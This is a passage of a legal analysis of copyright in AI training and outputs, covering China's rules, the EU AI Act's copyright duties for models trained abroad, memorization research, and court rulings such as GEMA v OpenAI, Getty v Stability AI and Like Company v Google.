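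Lawyers disagree about how risky it is for developers to train without licences. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), of the Chinese firm Han Kun, think that loading works into a training collection and storing them on servers very likely infringes the reproduction right. They also warn that large-scale scraping of a platform's data can be unfair competition if the result substitutes for the platform's own service. Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices* instead describes a system that is relatively relaxed about data collection and training but strict about what models generate.

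The text of the law better supports the strict reading, but the permissive one seems closer to what officials do. CSET doubts that the standard's more demanding measures are enforceable, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified, but attributes this to labelling requirements and sector-specific rules. Neither source proves that the CAC ignores copyright. The CAC could refuse a filing over training data without the public finding out, and officials must keep the trade secrets they learn during assessments confidential.

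The courts may therefore put more pressure on developers than the regulator does. Under the 2026 guidance, an owner who sues over a model's output first has to show that the model produced it and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it then has to provide evidence of where the training data came from and how it trained the model. This helps owners, who can rarely discover these facts themselves. The source of the data is also one of the factors for deciding who is liable, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). But the evidence rule doesn't help an owner whose work a developer copied for training unless the model produces something substantially similar.

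New legislation could settle the question. China still has no comprehensive AI law, but on 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on one, along with legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports no proposal on copyright in training data.

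A draft policy from the National Data Administration, published on 26 November and open for comment until 6 December, is more specific. The draft, reproduced in full in Jiemian News's *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026), would let companies train on data they have obtained lawfully, as long as they do not break the law, breach a contract or infringe anyone's rights. If a data contract does not specify how the data may be used, the buyer could train on them under the same conditions. The draft also encourages AI companies to offer money, data or models in exchange for good data, and to compensate creators with free AI tools.

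The permission depends on respecting other people's rights, which the draft says include copyright, so a developer still has to know whether unlicensed training infringes. Another provision could matter more. If a developer discovers after training that its data broke the rules, it could keep its rights in the finished model, provided it accepts legal liability and the law does not forbid this. An author could still sue for compensation, but would find it harder to argue that the developer should give up the model.

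## How the EU applies copyright duties to models trained abroad

China's filing rules apply to a foreign chatbot wherever its developer trained it. The EU's AI Act also imposes copyright duties on developers who offer a model there, but it requires no approval before launch and relies on the developer's own policy and published information. Lawyers disagree about whether a company that trained its model lawfully in Japan or the United States must have respected European opt-outs to sell that model in Europe.

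### The copyright policy and the training summary

Article 53(1) places two copyright duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Point (c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, including through state-of-the-art technologies. Point (d) requires the provider to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements but not from these two duties.

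Point (c) requires providers to have a policy, so a provider whose crawler reads opt-outs carefully but misses one on a badly configured website has probably met the duty. The copy it made may still infringe copyright if EU law applies to the copying.

The duties fall only on the model's provider. As Quintais points out, neither LAION nor Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes large archives of web pages, has to comply, even though developers train on their collections. This makes opt-outs hard to enforce, because a developer that downloads an archive may not be able to tell which pages carried an objection when someone else's crawler visited them.

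The European Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. Providers have to describe the public datasets, licensed data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data used to train a model, and explain how they respected opt-outs. For crawled material, they name their crawlers, state when they collected it and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. These lists will probably include a national newspaper's site but not that of a photographer with forty pages online.

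A foreign developer cannot easily object to the training-data summary on territorial grounds, because the duty concerns information about a product on sale in the EU and does not restrict what the developer may copy elsewhere. The summary may also help copyright owners sue abroad. For example, if a French publisher finds its domain listed in the summary for a model trained in California, it has some evidence for a claim in the United States.

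The duties take effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Both duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must also comply |

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines relax the last deadline. Providers of older models do not have to retrain them, or remove what the models learned from particular works, where this is impossible. If providers can no longer reconstruct part of the training data, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must disclose and justify the gap.

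The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through a package called the digital omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The proposal did not change either copyright duty.

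### Whether a recital can reach training in another country

Article 53 does not mention where training takes place, but Recital 106 calls on providers to comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they did the copying behind a model, so that none gains an advantage "by applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union". Companies of any nationality could gain that advantage through their choice of training location, as a French developer could by renting processors in Japan.

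In a blog post in late 2024, Quintais argued against recital 106, beginning with its legal status. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that recitals cannot create rights or duties of their own. In his view, the recital goes beyond clarifying Article 53 and adds a rule about foreign training that the article lacks.

Copyright law is territorial, so Quintais argues that a developer that does all its text and data mining outside the EU does not breach Article 4 of the directive. Selling the finished model in Europe involves no further mining. He finds it odd to punish a provider for failing to comply with EU copyright law when it has respected every copyright law that applied to it.

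The main reply is that the EU is setting a condition for selling models in its market. Giuseppe Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites, calls the duty a "market entry requirement". He relies on Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act, a binding provision that applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. On this view, a Japanese developer remains free to train as Japanese law allows and to sell the model outside the EU.

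EU law already lets the EU refuse some products because of how companies developed them abroad. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the EU's marketing ban could cover cosmetics whose ingredients companies had tested on animals outside the EU, if the companies relied on those tests to prove the products were safe. The tests may have been lawful, or even compulsory, where they took place. But the cosmetics ban was in an article of the regulation, and Quintais says the AI Act has no such article.

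The dispute is therefore about what Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires. Article 2 applies the duty to foreign providers but does not define it. Quintais can argue that a policy to comply with EU copyright law need only cover copying that the law governs. An opt-out under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive limits a European exception, which a Japanese developer does not need in order to copy works in Japan.

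This reading would leave the duty with very little effect on a provider that collects data and trains entirely outside the EU, because its policy could lawfully ignore every European opt-out. The article also refers to opt-outs that owners have expressed, and an owner can express one without knowing where anybody will train. Both readings fit the wording, but judges often use recitals to choose between possible readings, so the market-access reading seems somewhat stronger as an interpretation of the AI Act. Quintais makes a stronger case that a breach would not amount to copyright infringement.

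Under the market-access reading, a company that buys and scans printed books in California, as Anthropic did, might have to check each one for a reservation of rights before using the scans for a model it sells in Europe. A reservation in a printed book does not have to be machine-readable, so a crawler that follows robots.txt would not help find it.

Alexander Peukert proposes instead that the policy duty should depend on whether the provider scraped websites on servers in the EU. Quintais replied in the blog post that ordinary territoriality already leads to much the same result, because EU copyright law applies to scraping with a clear link to EU territory. Eleonora Rosati, a law professor at Stockholm University, goes furthest, arguing that EU copyright law itself may govern copying abroad because that copying is functionally essential to a model that people use in the EU.

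Several participants in this debate have links to organizations with a stake in it. Quintais wrote his 2025 brief for a project at the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, that was funded by Meta and Google. Both companies would benefit if recital 106 had no force. According to the brief, he worked in academic independence, and he had already published the argument in the earlier post, which drew on a working paper from November 2024. Rosati works with the International Federation of Reproduction Rights Organisations, whose members represent authors and publishers, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026). Both sides base their arguments on public legal texts, so readers can assess them without relying on either author's neutrality.

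### A model trained lawfully in Japan

Suppose a company in Osaka collects articles from French newspapers whose robots.txt files disallow AI crawlers. None of the newspapers sells a database for analysis. The company trains a general-purpose model on the articles in Japan, where the copyright exception for non-enjoyment use has no opt-out, and then offers the model in France.

| View | Does the AI Act require the company to respect the opt-outs? | Did the training infringe French copyright? |
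|---|---|---|
| Quintais | No, if all the copying, including the scraping, took place outside the EU | No, on the same condition |
| Peukert's compromise | Only if the company scraped websites on servers in the EU | No, if all the copying took place in Japan |
| Condition of sale | Yes | No |
| Rosati | Yes | Possibly, because EU law could govern the copying in Japan |

Even under Quintais's view, the company has to know how it collected the articles. If it ran its crawler on rented servers in Frankfurt, it infringed copyright in Germany by ignoring valid opt-outs.

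The AI Office could start by asking for the company's copyright policy and for documents showing how its crawler treated robots.txt. If the answers were inadequate, the Commission could evaluate the model, ask the company to change its practices, restrict or withdraw the model, or impose a fine. New practices would protect the newspapers only the next time the company collected data. Withdrawing the model would be more effective, but it would hurt French businesses that had built products on it. A fine, or a commitment from the company about its next model, seems more likely.

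The company could challenge the fine before the EU courts and argue that recital 106 cannot create a duty. The judges would then have to choose between the readings, without deciding whether anyone had infringed copyright.

The newspapers would be in a weaker position than the AI Office. They could sue over the training under Japanese law, but would probably lose because of the exception. A claim under French law would need some copying in France, or a court willing to accept Rosati's argument. They could also sue over copies in the chatbot's answers, or argue that the weights contain their articles, but both claims concern stages after training and depend on what the model reproduces.

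A competitor might also be able to enforce Article 53 through German unfair competition law, which lets companies sue rivals that break rules meant to regulate conduct in the market. A European developer that had respected opt-outs and paid for licences could try this, though the court would first have to accept that Article 53 is such a rule. Any damages would go to the competitor, not to the newspapers.

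### Foreign training in *Like Company v Google*

The *Like Company* case raises the possibility that EU copyright law itself applies to training abroad. At the hearing on 10 March 2026, the Court of Justice asked whether Google's training outside the EU escapes EU copyright rules (Preiss, 2026, *Gemini chatbot does not memorize copyrighted articles, Google tells EU judges*). Advocate General Szpunar suggested at the same hearing that training and output be looked at together.

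According to Guadamuz, Szpunar compared this to a book that someone reproduces without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google's lawyers wanted the court to analyze each act separately and cited *Austro-Mechana*, a cloud storage case in which the Court of Justice had done so. Szpunar answered that the comparison did not hold because that case was about private copying. Google also relied on international principles of tort law.

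Guadamuz objects to the comparison with a book because training turns the copies into a different product. He compares the process instead to a person who reads a copy in one country, travels to another and recites or summarizes it there. The recital may reproduce the work, but it is a separate act from making the copy that the person read. He warns that if courts merged the two acts, they could assume without checking that the statistical patterns in the weights are copies of the training data. He adds that an answer based on retrieval may be unrelated to the training.

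His argument is weakest for passages that a model has memorized. If the weights contain an article, bringing them into France looks more like importing a book than like a traveller's memory. But a court could address this by asking whether anybody copied the weights in France, without treating the training and the answer as one act. Google, which has an interest in keeping the stages separate, funded the study by Bonadio and others for which Guadamuz was the corresponding author.

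Treating the acts together might not even help European copyright owners. In *Nintendo v BigBen* (2017), a dispute over EU designs, the Court of Justice looked at a company's conduct as a whole to find where the first infringing act took place. A court that took this approach to a model trained in California might apply American law.

In his opinion of November 2026, Szpunar includes training outside the EU among the questions he considers hypothetical. He discusses chatbot answers separately, and considers that the press publishers' right can regulate them in line with the principle of territoriality. Rosati, whose work the opinion cites, notes that Szpunar warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from it.

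The judgment should follow within about six months of the opinion, according to AFP's *IA* (2026). Even if the judges answer the training questions, that would not settle the dispute over recital 106, because the Hungarian court asked about the copyright directives, not Article 53.

The Anne Frank case that The IPKat discusses also gives limited help to copyright owners who object to foreign training, because it concerns when an online work is communicated to the public in a country. A broad ruling could bring more chatbots and downloadable models under national copyright laws, but their developers would still have made the training copies abroad.

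### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act provides for a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, that companies can use to show how they comply. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its copyright chapter contains five measures.

| Measure | What a signatory promises | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | To write and apply one policy for all its models on the EU market, and say who is responsible for it | Publishing a summary of the policy is optional |
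| Lawful access | Not to bypass paywalls or other technical protection, and to keep crawlers away from sites that European courts or authorities recognize as persistent commercial infringers | It covers web crawling, but not every other way of obtaining files |
| Opt-outs | To follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable protocols | An objection in ordinary language may not count |
| Infringing answers | To take proportionate technical steps against them and forbid infringing uses | It does not guarantee that the model will never reproduce a work |
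| Complaints | To give owners a contact and deal with complaints fairly and within a reasonable time | It provides no compensation |

The measure on opt-outs covers robots.txt and any other protocol that a recognized standards body has adopted, or that is technically workable and widely used by copyright owners. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on a list of such protocols. Cornelißen reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common signal against AI training in robots.txt. The signal does not cover retrieval, so a publisher that uses it may still find its articles in a chatbot's answers.

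The Code largely avoids the dispute over recital 106. It does not limit its crawling measures to crawlers in the EU, so a signatory that trains in Japan has still promised to follow European opt-outs for a model it sells in Europe. Quintais, commenting on the first draft in 2024, called this approach "voluntary extraterritoriality" and found it consistent with EU copyright law, because a company may agree to a stricter standard than the law imposes.

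The first draft of the Code would have required signatories to check, before contracting with a dataset supplier, whether the supplier had respected opt-outs. The drafters later removed this measure. The final chapter covers crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. A developer that downloads an existing archive still needs a policy under Article 53, but the Code gives it little guidance on what to check.

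By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Google signed despite its concern that departures from EU copyright law could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

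Companies that have not signed the Code must show in other ways that they comply with Article 53, and the Commission's guidelines warn that they may receive more requests for information. Signing does not protect a company from copyright claims, but the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Meta and xAI are freer to argue that European opt-outs do not apply to their training in the United States, but they also have more reason to expect questions about it from the AI Office.

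## Whether a trained model is itself a copy

A developer that trained its model abroad can usually answer a European copyright claim by pointing out that it made the training copies there. That defense fails if the weights contain protected works, because storing the model on a German server or downloading it in Germany would then reproduce those works in Germany.

The collecting society GEMA used this argument against the music generator Suno. Suno trained its model in the United States, but according to the facts in LG München I (2026), the model is stored on edge servers in Germany, which are placed close to users to shorten response times. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ordered Suno to stop storing five songs and the chorus of a sixth as model parameters in Germany. The court listed this separately from Suno's copying for training in the United States, so the storage was an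 infringement in its own right. The judgment was not yet final when the music site laut.de reported it in *KI-Urteil* (2026).

To obey such an order, a developer may have to train a new model or stop hosting the old one in that country.

According to Verfassungsblog (2025), it is an open question whether memorization makes the model itself a copy, but researchers can measure how readily a model reproduces a given text.

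### How researchers measure memorization

The usual test begins with a passage from the training data. The researcher splits it into an opening and a continuation, gives the model the opening, and asks how likely the model is to produce the continuation word for word. Because the model computes a probability for each token in turn, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

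P(continuation, given the opening) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token given the opening, p₂ is the probability of the second given the opening and the first token, and so on. If a continuation has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, the product is about 0.68, so the model would write those four tokens in roughly two attempts out of three.

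The product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. The table assumes a continuation of 50 tokens, perhaps 35 to 40 English words, in which every correct token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of all 50 | Average attempts per exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 0.0014% | 70,000 |

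A result of 0.1% is strong evidence of memorization. A novelist can usually choose among several plausible words, so a model that has only learned how English works will often give the one the novelist chose a modest probability. Even a model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would produce the passage about once in a quadrillion attempts.

To obtain these figures, the researcher feeds in the whole passage once and reads off the probability of each token, rather than running the model a thousand times. An older version of the test always takes the model's most probable token and checks whether the result matches the passage, which gives only a yes or a no. The probability is a better guide to how often an ordinary user might receive the passage.

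### Which books models memorize

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have used for training.

The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the previous one. They treated the first 50 tokens of each passage as the opening and the next 50 as the continuation. *The Great Gatsby* produced about 27,000 passages. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the model, choosing at each step among its 40 most probable tokens, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing the continuation exactly.

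By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest.

Models also differ in how likely they are to repeat the same passage. Every model in the older Llama 1 family passed the threshold for one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, but the 30-billion-weight version was the most likely to repeat it, with a probability of about 35%.

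The test probably understates memorization, because it counts a continuation with one misplaced comma as a failure. Cooper and colleagues later found that they could often obtain a nearly exact continuation on the first attempt even when the exact one had a probability of only about 0.1%. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a passage is absent from the weights. The results also come from models that only continue a text. A chatbot built on the same weights may answer differently, because its developer has trained it to hold a conversation and may filter its answers.

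These findings suggest that the same model can store a copy of one book but not of another. That undermines the general claims in American lawsuits, where authors often say that models store copies of their books and developers reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations. The experts in *Kadrey v Meta* could not extract long passages of the plaintiffs' books, which is compatible with another Llama model reproducing Harry Potter. To prove that a model contains a copy of a book, an author needs evidence about that book and that model, which makes it harder for one author to sue on behalf of thousands.

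If an author wins a copyright case, an American court can order the destruction of infringing copies, such as bootleg DVDs, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it could also order the destruction of a model. A developer could defend itself by arguing that the copy inside the model is fair use, but this would probably be harder if it has published the weights for anyone to download.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

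In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model is a copy and reached opposite results within a week of each other. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which had sued two OpenAI companies over nine German song lyrics, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The case concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to the court, OpenAI kept its models on servers in several places in Europe, including one in Germany.

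The parties agreed that OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were or how its chorus went. Without searching the web, the chatbot returned lyrics that the judges found clearly recognizable, although it had changed some of the words. In some tests, the lawyers used customized versions of the chatbot whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all song lyrics. Those instructions may have encouraged it to answer, but they did not contain the lyrics.

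OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show that a user can make a chatbot write almost anything, it submitted a riddle of thirteen questions whose answers, joined together, contained lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, because it required the user to work out the text beforehand and lead the model to it word by word. GEMA had asked for the songs by title, which supplied almost none of the text, so the rest had to come from the model.

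The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. Mondaq quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorized tokens were "often close to 100%", but the judges did not need such measurements because they considered it sufficient to compare the lyrics with the answers.

Under German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. The judges found that both requirements, physical fixation and perceptibility, were met.

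The judges relied on the EU's wide definition of reproduction to decide whether the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights. An MP3 file discards much of the original sound and is still a copy. The judges also compared the weights to JPEG files that scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to identify a block of weights that held a particular song. OpenAI said that its models only reflect relationships learned from the whole training collection. The judges replied that it does not matter whether this is called learning or storing, as long as the model contains the lyrics in a form that it can reproduce.

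The lyrics were also indirectly perceptible, because anyone could display them on a screen by asking a simple question. The judges added that a copy is still a copy even if people need special knowledge, such as full access to the weights, to perceive it. Under this reasoning, a filter that stops a chatbot from displaying lyrics does not remove the copy from the model. The court found separate acts of reproduction in the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

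The judges relied on the purpose of the text and data mining exception when they refused to apply it to the lyrics in the model. They reasoned that the law allows copying for analysis without payment because such copies do not affect the owner's interest in exploiting the work.

Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the purpose of the exception. The second objection is more persuasive, because a developer cannot know for certain before training which works the model will memorize, so an otherwise lawful training run could infringe copyright in a handful of songs. But developers can reduce this risk by removing many of the duplicates from the training data. The judges cited research suggesting that models memorize mainly texts that appear many times in that data, as popular lyrics do.

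Some German academics accept the court's reasoning on copies in the model, according to Förster (2026). OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU, but *Like Company v Google* is a poor case for doing so. Advocate General Szpunar concludes in his opinion that using works for training involves acts of reproduction. Under that heading, he discusses the copies made before and during training separately from "the trained model in itself". Those copies are enough to justify his conclusion, so it doesn't imply that the weights are a copy. The question about the trained model is also one of the hypothetical questions about training, on which his views are partly provisional.

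### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator developed by Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures for training. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the image fits the user's request.

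The High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) explains why Getty dropped most of its copyright case shortly before closing arguments. Getty dropped its claim over training because it accepted that there was no evidence of any training or development in the United Kingdom, and British copyright covers only copying done there. It dropped its claim over the model's pictures because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples in evidence, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim. Its database claim depended on the other two, so Getty dropped that as well.

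Getty kept a claim for *secondary infringement*, which concerns dealing in infringing copies, whoever made them. British law forbids a business to import, sell or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Section 27(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 extends this to imported articles whose making in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, such as pirated books printed abroad. Getty argued that the rule also covered Stable Diffusion, because making the weights in the United Kingdom would have involved copying its photographs.

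The technical evidence was very different from that in Munich. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored copies of them, so it had to argue that a model could be an "infringing copy" anyway.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted part of this argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a developer does not escape the rule by offering a download instead of a disc. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, even though Stability had copied photographs while making it. She accepted that exposure to the photographs had altered the weights, but found that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025). Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that this was a finding on the evidence about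 one model.

The same judge gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, she said the appeal had a real prospect of success because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the statute. No court had considered the point before. According to *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'* (Tobitt, 2025), Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody has made an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 and had apparently not ruled by early December.

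Getty's appeal will leave much undecided, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge included in her order that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claims and that she had not ruled on them. *Getty* therefore does not establish that a developer may train on protected works in the United Kingdom.

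### Why the judgments differ

The courts reached different results largely because the evidence differed. In Munich, the chatbot repeated lyrics that OpenAI admitted using to train it, and the judges inferred that the weights contained the lyrics. If GEMA had shown only that OpenAI used the lyrics for training, the judges would have had no memorized text to treat as a copy. In London, Getty accepted that the weights contained no copies. The High Court would have had to decide whether Stable Diffusion stored a particular photograph if Getty had shown that the model could reproduce it from a short description.

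The courts also applied different statutory tests. The German judges had to decide whether OpenAI was reproducing the lyrics in Germany. Because the model was on German servers, they could identify an act there without knowing where OpenAI had trained it. The British judge had to decide whether Stability was dealing in an infringing copy, which meant treating the weights as if the company had made them in the United Kingdom. Only the Munich court had to consider whether the exception for text and data mining excused a copy inside a model.

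The two courts might still disagree on one point even if they had the same evidence. Mrs Justice Smith described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training, and treated this as a reason they were not a copy. The Munich judges thought that a pattern detailed enough to reproduce a song is a copy of it. A British court could adopt the Munich view for a memorized work without contradicting the result in *Getty*, but it would have to explain why patterns can sometimes store a work.

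### A compressed file and two models

The competing arguments are easier to compare using simple cases. Suppose a company brings three things into a country without the copyright owners' permission: an MP3 file of a song, a model that can reproduce one song from its training data, and a model trained on thousands of songs that can reproduce none of them.

| | Munich court | High Court in *Getty* | Getty's argument on appeal |
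|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 file | A copy | A copy, because it stores the song | An infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed |
| Model that reproduces one song | A copy of that song | Undecided, because Getty alleged no storage | An infringing copy if training in the UK would have infringed |
| Model that reproduces none | Not a copy, if it has memorized nothing | Not a copy | An infringing copy if training in the UK would have infringed |

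A model is only partly comparable to an MP3 file. Someone makes an MP3 to keep a particular song, and any suitable player will recover it, but a developer does not usually intend its model to keep any particular song. The model's weights are also far too small to hold the whole training collection, and a user has to ask for the song and may receive a different answer each time. These differences show that a model is not simply a compressed archive of everything its developer copied. They are less helpful to a developer whose model has memorized the song in question, because copyright protects individual works and applies to accidental copies too.

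For the model that reproduces one song, the hardest issue is how much of the song the user supplied. A program that prints random letters could eventually produce any lyric, but nobody would say it contains them all. To get a particular lyric on request, the user would have to enter the whole text. If a model needs only the title, its weights must hold most of the remaining information. This is a stronger reason for finding a copy than the song's appearance on the screen.

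The *Suno* case is less clear-cut than *GEMA v OpenAI* on this question. GEMA claimed that Suno's model contained the music, but GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted it with the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, and no melody. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA said it chose the most striking result for each song and that the other results infringed copyright too. If only one of the 176 results had resembled "Atemlos", its melody could still be in the weights, but a developer could argue more convincingly that the likeness came from the lyrics and chance. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the legal threshold for memorization need not match the one for scientific evidence. If a work appears only once in thousands of attempts, the practical risk to its owner may be small.

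A model that reproduces none of its training works is the most important case for developers, because most works in a large training collection probably leave no recoverable copy. It is hard to prove that a model reproduces none of them, because a prompt may fail when the text is absent, when the researcher asked in the wrong way, or when a filter blocked the answer. If the works are absent from the weights, neither the Munich court's reasoning nor the High Court's makes the model a copy.

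Getty's argument would change that in the United Kingdom. It has some support in section 27(3), under which an article's status depends on how somebody made it. But the article must also be a "copy", and an engine does not become a copy of a manual because its builder photocopied the manual while making it. If the Court of Appeal nevertheless agrees with Getty, British copyright law would work much like a market-access rule. A developer could train a model entirely abroad, make sure it memorized nothing, and still infringe by distributing it in the United Kingdom, if the developer knew or had reason to believe that the same training would have been unlawful in the United Kingdom.

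## Liability for the answers a model gives

A developer would have to build several models to train differently for each country, but it can change one model's answers from country to country fairly cheaply. A chatbot's operator generates each answer on request and usually knows roughly where the user is, so it can apply an extra filter to answers for users in Hungary, or search a shorter list of sites for them, without changing the model's weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this control, because other people then run the model.

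The law of the user's country is also the natural one to apply, because the text or picture appears there and a newspaper that loses a reader to the chatbot probably loses that reader there. A copyright owner who claims protection under Hungarian law can point to something that happened in Hungary, while owners who object to training done abroad often can't point to anything that happened in the country whose law they invoke.

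### The dolphin article and the press publishers' right

The article in *Like Company v Google* was about Kozsó's dolphins and appeared on 21 July 2023 on balatonkornyeke.hu, a free website that earns money from advertising. A user later asked Gemini to summarize it in Hungarian (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways, EU court adviser*).

Gemini's answer included an invented pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep. It gave the pool's volume as 1,000 cubic metres, but a pool of that size would hold 1,875. Bonadio, writing before the Advocate General's opinion, nevertheless described the summary as accurate. According to TechnoLlama's *First case on AI and copyright referred to the CJEU*, the Hungarian court had not included Gemini's answer in its request to the Court of Justice, which may explain the discrepancy.

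Like Company relies on the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, which lets publishers based in the EU control how online services copy their publications and make them available to the public. In an earlier case, Szpunar said the right aims to secure publishers a fair share of the revenue that online services earn from their work, according to SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation*. The right does not cover hyperlinks, individual words or very short extracts, and Like Company says Gemini's answers went beyond such extracts (Covington's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* (2025)). The right lasts for two years after the year of publication, so protection for the dolphin article expired at the end of 2025, but Like Company can still claim for the period in dispute, June 2023 to May 2024.

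Google argues that Gemini's output consists largely of unprotected facts and that it made no identical copies. If there were copies, Google argues that the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining cover them, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot*.

### Szpunar's test for retrieval and answers

Szpunar regards retrieval as an online use of a press publication, so the publishers' right applies, but not every use infringes it. His test, as summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), has four steps:

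1. Did the chatbot reach the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall or an effective technical block on scraping? If so, the copies it made during retrieval can infringe, even if the answer contains only facts.
2. Does the answer reuse the article's form of expression so recognizably and extensively that the user no longer needs the original? If so, the answer reproduces the article, even if the chatbot had lawful access.
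3. Does this happen systematically when users ask about the article? If so, the chatbot generally also makes the article available to the public, which is a separate infringement.
4. Is the provider responsible? It is if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively.

Changing the words is not enough to avoid the second step, because a paraphrase can still tell the story the way the article does. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by leaving their articles open to everyone.

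| Answer | Access | Reuse of expression | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts from an open article | Lawful | None | No infringement |
| A close paraphrase of an open article | Lawful | Recognizable, and it replaces the original | Reproduction, and also making available if it is systematic |
| A factual summary of an article behind a paywall that the chatbot bypassed | Unlawful | None | The copies made during retrieval infringe |

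In the second and third cases, the publisher must still show that the provider is responsible. A provider with good safeguards might escape liability for an occasional close paraphrase, but is unlikely to escape it for a system it built to get past paywalls. It is less clear whether ignoring robots.txt counts as unlawful access, because the file only contains a request to stay away and does not block crawlers.

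The second step leaves publishers without a remedy for much of the traffic they lose. A reader who only wants to know who won an election may not need the article after reading one sentence, but that sentence repeats a fact, which the publishers' right does not cover. Szpunar accepts this result because the right protects the investment in a publication and does not give publishers a monopoly on the news.

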